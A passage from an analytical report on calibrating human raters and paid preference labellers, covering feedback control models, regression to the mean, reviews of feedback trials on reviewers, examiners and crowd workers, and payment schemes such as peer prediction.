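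$$\sqrt{V}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0324k^2+0.01}{k(2-k)}}$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a report based on 100 shared items, with an error of 0.09.

| Fraction corrected | Long-run SD, 25 shared items | Long-run SD, 100 shared items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With 25 shared items, the best fraction of the reported gap to correct is about 0.42. Correcting the whole gap replaces the rater's old deviation with the report's error. If the rater starts out perfectly calibrated, full correction is worse than ignoring the reports during the first four rounds. Ignoring them permanently is worse than full correction, because drift accumulates and its standard deviation reaches 0.35 after twelve rounds. With 100 shared items, the report's error is small enough that full correction does almost no harm.

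The company can't choose *k*, but it can shrink the gap before reporting it. The best fraction, 0.42, is also the shrinkage factor a statistician would apply to a single round's estimate once the loop has settled. With that factor applied, a raw gap of −0.32 would be reported as −0.13. A rater who corrected all of the reported gap would do as well as the model allows. One who corrected half of it would end up at 0.17, still better than the 0.21 from correcting the raw gap in full.

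New raters should correct more of the gap between their ratings and the pool's, because their deviations are probably larger than those of raters who have already had several reports. If new raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best correction after the first report is about 74% of the gap. Speed matters in a short contract, because a rater who starts 0.5 points too strict and corrects a fifth of the gap each week is still about 0.13 points too strict after six reports, on average.

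Real raters probably don't correct the same fraction every time. Crossley and colleagues describe some examiners who considered changing only once the evidence passed a threshold. Hartwell and Campion's interviewers moved back towards the mean by about 0.27 points for each point of reported deviation, and some of that movement would have happened without a report, since extreme averages tend to be less extreme the next time. If labellers respond that weakly, under-correction is a bigger danger than over-correction. The exceptions are likely to be raters who are anxious or fear for their jobs.

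### When the pool moves together

A report that compares a rater with the pool can't show drift that the whole pool shares. If every rater becomes 0.05 points more lenient each round, the pool is 0.6 points too lenient after twelve rounds, but raters who match its average will have received twelve good reports.

By then the reports can make a rater less accurate. A rater who has become only 0.1 points more lenient over those twelve rounds now appears 0.5 points too strict. If they follow the report, their error grows from 0.1 points to 0.6.

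The reports can even start the drift. Suppose a lenient rater scores 0.4 points above the pool average and a strict rater scores 0.4 below it. If the lenient rater corrects half the gap and the strict rater corrects a quarter, they end up 0.2 above and 0.3 below the old average. They are closer together, but their joint average has fallen by 0.05. The effect fades as the gaps close, unless drift or new raters keep reopening them.

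Hartwell and Campion's data fit this pattern. Lenient interviewers changed more than severe ones, possibly because hiring a bad employee is more embarrassing than rejecting a good one. Over the study's four periods, the average disagreement between two interviewers of the same applicant fell from 0.21 to 0.16 points, while the mean score fell by about 0.03 points a period. Hartwell and Campion did not compare the interviewers with a fixed standard, so applicants getting weaker over time could also explain the lower scores.

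### Matching the pool without judging better

A rater can also match the pool's mean without becoming more accurate. Suppose a rater scores every response 0.5 points too low, so the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true scores) is 0.25. After reading the report, the rater adds one point to a random half of the responses. Half the scores are now 0.5 too low and half are 0.5 too high. The rater's mean now matches the pool's exactly, but the mean squared error is still 0.25.

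This rater's scores are now worse for training a reward model. The rater's constant severity used to cancel out when a developer compared two of the rater's own scores. Now, when one response is truly half a point better than another, the worse one scores higher a quarter of the time, because it receives the extra point and the better one doesn't.

Central tendency can look just as harmless. The table compares four invented raters, assuming that true quality has a standard deviation of 1.0 and that raters make no other errors. The third rater halves every response's distance from the average, so a response that is truly 1.5 points above average is scored only 0.75 above it. The fourth doesn't read the responses and assigns scores at random in the pool's usual proportions.

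| Rater | Mean compared with the pool | SD of scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores everything 0.5 too low | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Also adds a point to a random half | 0 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| Halves every distance from the average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scores at random in the pool's proportions | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

A report that showed only means would flag the first rater and pass the other three, including the one who contributes nothing. Adding the spread would expose the third. The fourth matches the pool's entire distribution, so only item-by-item differences on shared responses can expose this rater. A company that tells or pays raters to match the pooled distribution is therefore asking for something that requires no judgement.

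Real raters show a milder effect. In *Effects of a rater training on rating accuracy in a physical examination*, training brought the raters' overall strictness closer to that of the reference observers but had no measurable effect on the accuracy of individual scores. In a test of written English that Crossley and colleagues cite, individual feedback brought raters closer together but made their scores worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, which lowered overall reliability.

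The sample report guards against this by grouping the shared items by whether other raters scored them low, in the middle or high. Positive differences on weak responses and negative differences on strong ones suggest central tendency. The grouping must use many raters' scores, because a high score from one person is partly luck. With the same spread of quality and noise of 0.9 per score, a sound rater will seem to shrink the differences between responses by 45% when compared with a single colleague, but by only about 7% against the average of ten.

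### When to add anchors and worked examples

The comparison should include anchors whenever the company uses ratings across several rounds, since the pool may have drifted between rounds. The company should check the whole pool against the anchors before it sends any reports. If the pool has drifted, the reports should show each rater's distance from the anchored standard instead of from the pool's average. One rater's anchor scores are usually too few to support a conclusion about that rater, as the wide range in the sample report shows, but the pool's combined scores are precise enough to correct the standard that every rater is compared with.

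Worked examples (responses with a score and the reasons for it) are most useful when raters disagree about what the instructions mean. Signs of this are that a rater's mean is normal but their scores on individual items differ widely from the pool's, or that their scores differ from the pool's on only one kind of response. Telling such a rater to score higher or lower would shift their correct scores along with the wrong ones.

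Research on training supports the use of examples. In frame-of-reference training, raters practise on sample performances and learn how the agreed standard applies to each. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to training raters to avoid errors such as leniency, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). In an experiment reported in *Rater training*, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy compared with a rigorous control group, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain.

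New raters have the most to learn from explanations. Johnson and Mercer (2019), in *Learning to think alike*, studied feedback conversations between examiners and found that they show less experienced examiners how the professional community interprets the wording of its marking rules. The less experienced raters in the ETS survey also wanted more frequent feedback. Collecting 25 shared items takes time, so the report can't compare a rater with the pool often, but an explanation can appear as soon as the rater submits a score.

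In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) points out that immediate explanations are rare in practice because they take so much effort to prepare, and proposes choosing some of the responses for feedback automatically. A labelling company could look for candidates among shared items on which most raters agree, and have a supervisor write the explanations. It should leave out items on which the instructions allow more than one answer, or it will teach raters to copy the supervisor's taste.

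A response used as a worked example can no longer serve as a hidden anchor for anyone who has seen it, or for colleagues who may have heard about it. The company therefore needs separate sets of responses for teaching and checking, and has to replace the teaching examples whenever it changes the instructions.

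## Whether comparative feedback works: the trials

Raters can understand a feedback report, accept what it shows and still score as before. To test whether comparative feedback changes scoring, researchers need a group that receives it, a similar group that doesn't, and a measure that doesn't depend on which items each rater scored. Most studies lack at least one of these, including some with impressive results.

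### A randomised trial with grant reviewers

Foundation Dam, a Norwegian funder of health projects, pays reviewers 220 kroner per application. The average reviewer assessed 75 applications in 2017. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021) randomised 42 of these reviewers to one of two kinds of report for the 2018 calls.

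Nineteen reviewers received individual one-page reports comparing their average score, the distribution of their scores and the share of applications they had judged ineligible with the figures for the whole committee. The first covered the previous year and arrived two days before reviewing began. The second covered the current round and arrived ten days before the deadline, when the average reviewer had finished 70% of the work and could still change it. The other 23 reviewers received one general report, with a chart of the committee's scores but nothing about their own. One of them fell ill and did no reviews.

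Three reviewers assessed each application. Hesselberg and colleagues measured agreement by comparing pairs of reviewers from the same group who had read the same application.

| | General report: 2017 | General report: 2018 | Individual report: 2017 | Individual report: 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between two reviewers' scores (scale of 1 to 10) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Pairs that agreed on eligibility | 86% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
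| Mean score | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

The gap between reviewers' scores narrowed in both groups, by an estimated 0.32 points with individual reports and 0.15 with general ones in the statistical model. The 0.17-point difference favours individual reports but may be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.42, *p* = 0.228). The gap had also started 0.24 points wider in the individual-report group, which left more room for improvement.

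The trial was probably too small to detect the effect of even a report that worked perfectly. A report on averages and distributions can correct how a reviewer uses the scale, but it can't resolve disagreements about a particular application. Suppose differences in severity account for a fifth of the variance in the differences between two reviewers' scores. Removing them completely would multiply the average gap by $\sqrt{0.8}$, reducing it from 2.20 to 1.97 points. The standard error of the comparison between the groups was 0.15, so a trial of this size would detect a gain of 0.23 points only about a third of the time. The result still makes a large benefit unlikely, because the top of the confidence interval, 0.42 points, is only about a fifth of the original gap.

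The measure of agreement also doesn't detect when a whole group of reviewers moves closer to the rest of the committee. In 2017, reviewers in the individual group scored 0.6 points lower on average than those in the general group, either by chance or because they had weaker applications. If the reports had persuaded all of them to score half a point higher, the gaps between their own scores would have stayed the same. The difference between the two groups' mean scores did shrink, from 0.6 to 0.4 points, although the groups reviewed different sets of applications.

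The trial compares two reports, so it can't show the effect of either one compared with no report. Hesselberg and colleagues chose this design because they expected reviewers who received nothing to ask for feedback. The general report also showed the committee's distribution, and a reviewer who remembered giving mostly 8s and 9s could have drawn the same conclusion from it as from an individual report.

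The groups differed in the other direction on eligibility. Agreement rose from 86% to 93% among reviewers who got the general report and hardly changed among those who got individual ones (*p* = 0.006 for the difference in trends). Yet the individual reports had advised reviewers who rejected many applications to reconsider, while the general report didn't mention eligibility. Hesselberg and colleagues have no explanation and suspect an artefact. They may be right, but feedback sometimes does harm. Kluger and DeNisi found in a 1996 review, which Hartwell and Campion cite, that feedback lowered performance in a third of cases.

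Of the 18 reviewers who answered the survey about the individual reports, 17 wanted one again. But 12 of 15 also wanted the general report again, so raters' enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a report works. Hesselberg and colleagues still think it may be reasonable to send the individual reports, because a spreadsheet can produce them at almost no cost.

### Extreme raters move back without feedback

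Suppose a company measures all its raters' average scores, sends reports to the strictest and most lenient raters, and measures them again. Their averages will probably be closer to the overall average the second time, even if none of them read the reports. This is regression to the mean. A rater who looks extreme is usually somewhat extreme but has also, by chance, misjudged several responses in the same direction, and those chance errors are unlikely to repeat.

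How far the averages move back depends on the reliability of the measurement, which is the share of the variance in measured deviations that comes from real differences between raters:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the raters' true deviations from the pool, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The earlier figures for new raters, 0.3 for true deviations and 0.18 for the error with 25 well-compared labels, give a reliability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.0324), or about 0.74. To predict a rater's next measurement, we multiply the current one by the reliability. A rater measured as 0.6 points too lenient will, on average, measure about 0.44 points too lenient next time. Without a control group, this 0.16-point drop would look like an effect of the report. If raters' standards also drift between measurements, the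 apparent improvement is larger.

The pool as a whole doesn't become more uniform. In a pool of 200 raters with these figures, about 31 would measure more than half a point from the average. Their deviations would shrink by about a quarter in the next round, but chance would push other raters past half a point, so the total would stay at about 31.

To avoid mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of the report, a company can track the spread of all its raters' averages, or their agreement on shared items, instead of following only the raters it flagged. It can also withhold the report from a random half of the flagged raters. The averages in that half will regress just as much, so any extra movement in the other half is probably due to the report.

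### Reports without a control group

In the largest of these studies, Hartwell and Campion analysed more than 20,000 job interviews over four and a half years. Managers emailed the report to every interviewer, so there was no control group. Interviewers moved back towards the mean by about 0.27 points for each point of reported deviation. They would have moved that much without a report if their averages in successive periods were equally spread out and correlated at 0.73, because 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A correlation of that size is plausible over a year, so this result can't show that the report had any effect.

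The improvement in agreement described earlier is better evidence, because regression to the mean would not make two interviewers of the same applicant disagree less. But the interviewers also took 12 hours of training every September, half of it practice in scoring recorded interviews. And only 24 of the 62 interviewers who gave ratings before the first report gave ratings in every later period. If those who disagreed most with their colleagues were the most likely to leave, agreement would have improved even if no one changed how they rated.

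In *“On the same page”?* (2017), Sturman, Ostini and colleagues gave 16 Queensland family doctors who examine medical students a summary of all the examiners' marks from the previous 18 months. The summary identified examiners by code, and each doctor knew only their own. It showed every examiner's average and spread, and highlighted significant differences between the averages. The examiners had marked each student on one diagnosis case and one treatment case, using a scale from 1 to 7.

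On the diagnostic case, examiners who had been stricter than the median raised their marks by 0.37 points after the feedback, and the more lenient ones lowered theirs by 0.18. The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 0.37 estimate is 0.14 to 0.28, which doesn't contain it, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint. On the treatment case, the changes were smaller or equally uncertain.

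Regression to the mean could explain much of this pattern, because Sturman and colleagues sorted the examiners by the same marks they used as the baseline for measuring change. Examiners' average marks were unstable even before anyone received feedback. The correlation between their 2012 and early 2013 averages was 0.42 on the diagnostic case and 0.18 on the treatment case. At 0.42, an examiner who was 0.6 points too lenient in 2012 would, on average, be only about 0.25 points too lenient the next year.

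Sturman and colleagues found no effect of the feedback once they controlled for the difficulty of the cases. But the study is weak evidence either way, because only eight examiners worked both before and after the feedback, so the analysis had almost no chance of detecting an effect. The test statistics in the paper imply that the researchers estimated five quantities from eight data points for the diagnostic case, and six from seven for the treatment case. With so few data points relative to the quantities estimated, a *t* statistic has to exceed 3.2 for the diagnostic case and 12.7 for the treatment case to reach significance, compared with about 2 in a large study.

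Sturman and colleagues also asked examiners to rate their own strictness, and concluded that these self-ratings became less accurate after the feedback, but their results may show the opposite. The correlation between self-ratings and average marks changed from 0.29 to −0.52 on the diagnostic case and from 0.67 to −0.80 on the treatment case. A high self-rating meant strict, and strict examiners give low marks, so accurate self-ratings should correlate negatively with marks. If the researchers used the marks as they stood, as their description of the method suggests, the self-ratings became much more accurate. If they reversed the scale first, the self-ratings became less accurate. Either way, seven of the 15 examiners who answered a survey planned no change to their marking, so knowing how strict they were would not have changed their marks.

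*Impact of Structured Feedback on Examiner Judgements in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations* (Wong, Roberts and Thistlethwaite, 2020) compared clinical examiners' marks in one year's exam with their marks in the next. About eight weeks before the second exam, the examiners received reports that compared them with colleagues at the same station and ranked them by strictness. The variance due to examiners' strictness fell by 40.56% between the two exams.

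That figure comes from 26 of the 141 examiners who took part in the first year and 26 of the 111 who took part in the second. These examiners marked in both years and worked at a station that the school used twice, but the 26 weren't the same people each year. Among the 51 examiners who marked in both years, the fall was 35.65%. The table also includes a second estimate from the same analysis, for severity that an examiner shows only at particular stations.

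| Source of variance | 51 examiners: before | 51 examiners: after | 26 examiners: before | 26 examiners: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity at every station | 7.91 | 5.09 | 9.59 | 5.70 |
| Severity at particular stations | 0 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.56 |
| Both together | 7.91 | 7.77 | 9.59 | 8.26 |

A student who meets an examiner at one station is affected by both kinds of severity. Together they fell by only 2% among the 51 examiners and by 14% among the 26. Most of the reported improvement may therefore come from how the model divided the variance in each year. The model can separate the two kinds of severity only with data from examiners who work at more than one station, and an estimate of exactly zero often indicates that the data contained too little information to separate them.

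The second exam also included 60 examiners who had received no report. Comparing their variance with that of the 51 would have been a rough test of the feedback, but the paper doesn't include this comparison. Wong and colleagues draw no causal conclusion and point out that examiners may become more consistent just from experience.

### Feedback on essays and speaking tests

Beginners can correct their severity quickly. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Individualized feedback to raters in language assessment*, randomly assigned 93 native Chinese speakers with no rating experience to receive feedback once, twice or not at all. Huang's doctoral thesis, *Individualized feedback to raters* (2018), appears to describe the same trial and gives the schedule. All participants rated 100 texts by learners of Chinese on the first day. On the second day, the feedback groups received their results, and everyone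 then rated 100 new texts. A week later they rated 100 more.

Both feedback groups ended up with smaller differences in severity than the control group. Randomisation makes it unlikely that practice or regression to the mean explains this, because the control group had the same practice and measurements. Raters who received feedback twice were also more consistent than those who received it once.

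The results after a week are harder to interpret. The group with two rounds of feedback kept its improvement in severity, while the group with one round kept its improvement in consistency. There is no obvious reason for this difference. With several outcomes and three groups, part of the pattern is probably chance, so it would be unwise to base a feedback schedule on it.

Huang measured severity with a many-facet Rasch model. In the thesis abstract, Huang calls the feedback individualised but doesn't specify whether it compared raters with the pool, the model's estimates or experts. The trial is therefore good evidence that beginners can respond to information about their own scoring, but weaker evidence that a report comparing them with the pool would work.

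In an earlier study, *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) did base their feedback on a statistical model. They estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods of a scoring session for the Golden State Examination. They gave the results to the raters' supervisors, called table leaders, who interpreted them and passed them on to the raters. The raters drifted towards the mean.

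Hoskens and Wilson had planned to compare these raters with a control group, but the comparison failed, they believe because of contamination among the table leaders. For example, a leader who has learned from the feedback that raters are marking down short essays can hardly avoid mentioning it to everyone at the table. The control group then receives some of the feedback, which makes feedback look less effective than it is. Without a valid control group, though, the drift towards the mean could also be statistical regression. A labelling company running its own trial can reduce contamination by randomising whole teams, but it will then need more raters.

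Feedback may help experienced raters less. In *Investigating the effect of classroom-based feedback on speaking assessment* (2022), 20 raters scored speaking tests by 300 people in three phases and received both training and feedback, so the study can't show which of the two helped. Differences in the raters' severity shrank, but the improvement did not seem to last. Experienced raters benefited less than inexperienced ones, possibly because they had less to correct.

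### Feedback with reference answers

A company with agreed scores for some items can show raters their errors on those items instead of how they compare with other raters. This costs more and doesn't always work better.

Sykes, Novaković and colleagues (2009), in *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, tested two kinds of feedback on 33 experienced markers of an English exam for 16-year-olds. Each marked 100 answers to one question worth up to 30 marks, in five batches of 20. Some received a graph of how far their marks were from reference marks that two principal examiners had agreed on. The others received a graph showing only where they had departed from their own usual standard. For each kind of feedback, one group received it once, after the second batch, and another received it after the second, third and fourth batches.

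The average distance from the reference marks was 2.55 marks in the first batch and 2.43 in the second. It fell to 2.02 after the first feedback and then to 1.75, before ending at 1.88. Sykes and colleagues found no advantage for either kind of feedback, or for repeating it.

Markers who never saw the reference marks moved towards them about as fast as markers who did, so the content of the feedback probably didn't cause the change. The markers may have improved with practice or paid more attention because someone was checking their work, or the later batches may have been easier to mark. Sykes and colleagues had no group without feedback, so they couldn't rule out any of these explanations.

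They also measured the size of errors but not their direction, so a marker who went from two marks too low to two marks too high would appear not to have changed. Their measure could therefore miss the swings between severity and leniency that repeated feedback caused in three earlier studies they cite, one of them by Hoskens and Wilson. In the simple control-loop model of the previous section, a rater who corrects by more than the reported gap would swing in this way. Exam boards have another reason to avoid late feedback. If a marker is consistently two marks too severe, the board can add two marks to every score they gave, but if the marker changes halfway through, the board needs two different corrections.

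The gains from feedback can also disappear quickly. Sykes and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Shaw in which markers became more accurate up to the third and fourth batches but had returned to their initial accuracy by the fifth. Shaw suspected fatigue. This study had no control group either.

A trial by Volkov and colleagues was closer to commercial labelling, because the raters worked online and saw feedback on their own recent work. The researchers picked 30 raters with low agreement from those who score a Canadian test of English. They randomly divided the raters into three groups, each with five raters of speaking and five of writing. Over eight weeks, raters in one group saw their own scores beside those of benchmark raters. The second group received the same number of responses with benchmark scores, but no comparison with their own. The third group received nothing.

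Speaking raters who saw the personal comparison began to agree more often after four or five weeks, but the improvement didn't last. Writing raters didn't improve with either kind of feedback. Because the raters were chosen for low agreement, any improvement could partly reflect regression to the mean. In principle, the control group accounts for this, but with only five raters in each group, one person's unusual week can noticeably change the result. If the delay is real, the benefit would arrive just as a short project, such as the six-week contract Lambert describes, was ending.

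The clearest gains came from feedback that explained the score. In two experiments with newly trained raters, Attali gave immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses. Some raters received a written explanation of the correct score, others received a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses, and a control group received no feedback. Feedback made the raters more accurate, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation. This fits what ETS raters had asked for in a survey by Wendler and colleagues. A form is also probably quicker for a supervisor to fill in than a paragraph is to write.

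Hesselberg and colleagues describe another positive result, from an experiment by Sattler and colleagues on training for grant reviewers. Participants who took an online course with an 11-minute video reached a reliability of 0.89, against 0.61 for those who received only written information. But they were matching descriptions to scores on the scale, not reviewing applications. Real applications are harder to score because reviewers have to weigh strengths against weaknesses themselves, whereas the descriptions already included that judgment.

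### Choosing between the pool and reference answers

The table shows what each kind of feedback compared raters with, and whether the researchers also followed raters who did not receive it.

| Study | Comparison shown to raters | Raters without this feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Committee's average and distribution | Yes, but they saw the committee's distribution |
| Hartwell and Campion | Averages of all interviewers | No |
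| Sturman and colleagues | Averages and spreads of all examiners | No |
| Wong and colleagues | Examiners at the same station and all examiners | No |
| Huang and Chen | Not specified in the abstract | Yes |
| Hoskens and Wilson | Severity estimates from a statistical model | Yes, but contaminated |
| Sykes and colleagues | Experts' marks or the marker's own usual standard | No |
| Volkov and colleagues | Benchmark raters' scores | Yes |
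| Attali | Score for the same response, with reasons | Yes |

None of these studies randomly assigned some raters to be compared with the pool and others with reference answers, so the evidence for preferring either comparison is indirect. Attali's experiments produced better results than Hesselberg's trial, but both the raters and the feedback differed. Attali gave new raters immediate feedback that explained individual scores. Hesselberg's raters had all reviewed in the previous year, and they received feedback twice, in summaries of dozens of reviews.

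Attali's approach takes its reference scores and explanations from ordinary raters who have already scored the same response, so it doesn't need a panel of experts. Everyone who scores that response later sees a summary of them. A company could therefore use its own rater pool as the source of feedback and still give raters something more useful than an average. The extra work is in collecting explanations and having several people score each response used for feedback.

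The trials also used different measures of success. Hesselberg and colleagues measured whether reviewers agreed, while Attali measured accuracy. Sturman and colleagues cite a study by Hemmer in which examiners became stricter after discussing their marks as a group, a change that measuring agreement alone could miss.

Explained reference answers have better support for new labellers, because Attali's experiments and Huang and Chen's trial found gains among beginners who received individual feedback. For an experienced labeller whose scores are consistently too high or too low, a comparison with the pool is easy enough to try, but the company should expect a small effect and withhold the report from a randomly chosen group. Neither group's results suggest that averages alone will help a labeller who misreads the instructions. Hesselberg and colleagues suspect that their individual reports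 had so little effect partly because they showed reviewers how their scores were distributed but not how to interpret or weigh the criteria.

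## Calibrating labellers who are paid, anonymous and rotating

Foundation Dam paid its grant reviewers, but it knew who they were and had worked with them the year before. A company that buys preference labels may know its labellers only as account numbers and lose many of them within weeks. Pay, anonymity and turnover often occur together, but they interfere with calibration in different ways and need different remedies.

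### Paying labellers to agree

A company can't easily check preference labels against right answers, so it may reward agreement instead. Suppose it pays a labeller 10 cents for each choice that matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. A labeller prefers response B but expects 70% of the others to choose A. Choosing A earns 7 cents on average and choosing B earns 3 cents, so answering honestly costs the labeller 4 cents. If the company instead pays the bonus for matching the majority of three colleagues, the difference grows to 5.6 cents, with A earning 7.8 cents on average and B earning 2.2.

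The resulting labels agree more often but reflect labellers' preferences less accurately. If 70% of labellers prefer A and label honestly, a Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.85 logits between the responses. If half of those who prefer B choose A to earn the bonus, 85% choose A and the gap roughly doubles to 1.73. The chance that two labellers agree rises from 58% to about 75%, so a manager who tracks agreement would conclude that the bonus had worked.

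Comparative feedback can have the same effect without any bonus, if labellers believe the company uses it to set pay or decide who stays. It even helps them guess the majority's choice, because it shows how the majority tends to choose. A company that gives such feedback should therefore not use it to set pay, and should tell its labellers so.

### Other ways to pay

Under flat pay, labellers earn the same whichever response they choose, so they have no financial reason to misreport their preference, but also none to read the responses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which models how preference annotators respond to monitoring and pay, argues that unmonitored annotators will start labelling at random to save effort, without assuming that they mean to do bad work. Paying per label strengthens that temptation, because the fastest labellers then earn the most per hour.

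The company could instead pay a bonus for each hidden anchor a labeller matches. Suppose anchors make up 5% of the work, a careful labeller matches 85% of them and someone who guesses matches 50%. Suppose also that careful reading takes two extra minutes per pair, worth 50 cents at $15 an hour. Care raises the chance of earning a bonus on each label by only 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75 percentage points, so the bonus has to be about $29 to cover the extra time. A careful labeller would then earn an average of about $1.21 in bonuses per label, more than twice the cost of that time. Using anchor results to decide who gets more work is cheaper, provided that the company doesn't drop people over a handful of unlucky answers.

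Paying labellers for accuracy on anchor items pushes them towards the experts' choices. The company wants this when its instructions settle the answer, as with a factual error. But when the items are two poems, A and B, a labeller who prefers B and expects the expert to have chosen A still has the same reason to misreport.

Peer-prediction payments are meant to reward honest labelling without reference answers. The company pays labellers for agreeing with each other, but pays more when they agree on an answer that is usually rare. Suppose response A is longer than response B, and 80% of labels on similar pairs favour the longer response. A labeller who prefers B expects only 70% of the others to choose A, because their own reaction is some evidence of how others will react. When two labellers match, the company pays each of them one unit divided by the usual share of that answer, which is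 1.25 units for A and 5 for B. The labeller who prefers B therefore expects to earn 0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875 units by answering A, and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 by answering B.

*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a scheme of this type, called peer truth serum. It was meant for biases that many workers share, which collecting more answers can't remove. In experiments on tasks where accuracy could be measured, the bonus corrected such biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

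Labellers can still exploit such a payment by coordinating their answers. In the example, two honest labellers both choose A 66% of the time and both choose B 6% of the time, so each earns an average of 1.125 units per label. If everyone always answers A, each earns 1.25. The company can remove this gain by recalculating the usual shares from current labels, because A's share would rise to 100% and the payment would fall to 1.

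The form of the payment matters too. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that traditional schemes make honesty the best strategy only for workers who value the score linearly, so that two units are worth exactly twice as much as one. Companies often prefer payment rules that aren't linear in the score. If the company in the example paid a fixed 10 cents for any label with a positive score, answering A would earn the payment 70% of the time and answering B 30%, so the labeller would again have a reason to answer A even if they honestly preferred B. The paper proposes a stronger guarantee, under which answering honestly gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy. No existing scheme naturally meets it without strong assumptions.

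Experiments with online workers have found mixed support for peer-based payments. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared social and financial incentives on a content-labelling task. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial incentive to think about how their peers would answer. In one such scheme, Bayesian Truth Serum, workers give both an answer and a prediction of other people's answers, and are rewarded for answers that turn out more common than people predicted.

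Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, tested Bayesian Truth Serum against screening and training. They collected 68,000 annotations from anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for tasks ranging from estimating the number of people in a photograph to judging whether a tweet was credible. Screening workers for relevant aptitudes and giving them brief training improved the labels more than Bayesian Truth Serum did. One of their quality measures was agreement with the most common answer, which herding would also increase, but the gains also appeared when they compared workers with experts.

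A flat rate is probably the safest way to pay for preference labels, with clear-cut anchors to catch labellers who don't read the items. Peer prediction is worth testing where no reference answers exist, but it can only influence labellers who understand and trust the formula.

### Feedback for crowd workers

Some people work for feedback rather than money. *Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) compared paid workers on Mechanical Turk with volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to see how they compare with others. Everyone saw 30 screenshots of websites for half a second each and rated their appeal from 1 to 9, then rated the same 30 again. The volunteers' two ratings of a screenshot differed by 0.85 points on average, and those of ordinary paid workers by 0.95. Paid workers with approval rates above 98% and at least 1,000 completed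 tasks were about as consistent as the volunteers, at 0.86.

Adding the comparison to the pay did not make ordinary paid workers more consistent. Their repeat ratings differed by 1.01 points when they received both, against 0.95 when they received only money (*p* = 0.16). But workers saw the comparison only after their last rating, so it could motivate them but not teach them anything. The study also measured consistency, so someone who was two points too lenient both times would count as perfectly consistent. The gap between volunteers and paid workers is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because the analysis treats each person's 30 pairs of ratings as if they came from different people. The gap may also reflect who chooses to volunteer.

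In *Learning from the Crowd*, Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues (2016) asked about 240 Mechanical Turk workers to mark which ingredients in photographs of 20 meals contained protein, fat, carbohydrate or fibre. The workers received feedback only on the middle ten meals, so they could still apply it to the last five. The table shows the change in accuracy from the first five meals to the last five, in percentage points.

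| Feedback on the middle ten meals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.59 |
| A dietitian's answer, with an explanation | +7.48 |
| All other workers' answers and how common each was | +2.98 |
| Other workers' most popular answer | +1.56 |
| Other workers' verdict on the answer | −0.18 |
| The same verdict, with the number who agreed | −0.40 |

Mamykina and colleagues tested whether each group's change differed from zero, and found a significant change only for the dietitian's feedback and the full distribution. A fairer test is to compare each group with the one that received no feedback. I calculate from the published statistics that the full distribution still beat no feedback by 3.6 points (*p* of about 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). It beat the single most popular answer by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

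This is the closest evidence that anonymous paid workers can learn from the distribution of their pooled answers, but the task suited the method. The most popular answer was right for only 27 of 60 ingredients, and workers usually erred by leaving something out. A worker who had noticed only the fibre in an avocado could therefore learn about the fat from someone else's equally incomplete answer. A preference labeller who sees that 30% of colleagues chose response B learns that opinions differ, but not what those colleagues noticed. Labellers would probably learn more from colleagues' short reasons than from counts.

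Mamykina and colleagues also worry that a few early wrong answers could mislead everyone who sees them. Their workers could revise an answer after seeing the feedback. A labelling company that allows this should store the first answer and train on it, because a revised answer partly repeats other labellers' answers.

### What anonymity prevents

Most forms of anonymity don't harm calibration. Hartwell and Campion's interviewers could not identify one another in their reports, but their managers could follow each of them for years. Similarly, the company can estimate a labeller's severity and drift without knowing their name, as long as the same code stays with that person.

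A developer can't track a labeller's drift if the labeller's code doesn't last. Suppose a vendor issues new codes with each of six weekly deliveries, and a labeller rates 25 well-compared items a week. The developer appears to see six people, each with a severity estimate that has a standard error of 0.18. With one lasting code, the standard error would fall to 0.07 by the sixth week if the labeller's standard stayed the same, and the developer could compare early and late labels to check whether it had. The company also can't enforce a decision to drop a labeller who can return under a new account.

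Even then, the company can still detect pool-wide drift, because it can compare anchor labels across batches without knowing who produced them. It can also explain each answer's score immediately, since this requires no labeller history.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. A vendor may have rater codes that it doesn't pass on, so a developer should ask in the contract for a stable rater code on every label.

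### Shared accounts and chatbot answers

A stable code can also mislead a company if more than one person uses it. Suppose two people share an account, one 0.4 points too lenient and the other 0.4 too strict. If they split each week's work equally, their errors cancel in the account's average, and neither would see anything to correct in a comparative report. If one takes over from the other after a month, the company sees a drift of 0.8 points and may retrain someone whose standard never changed.

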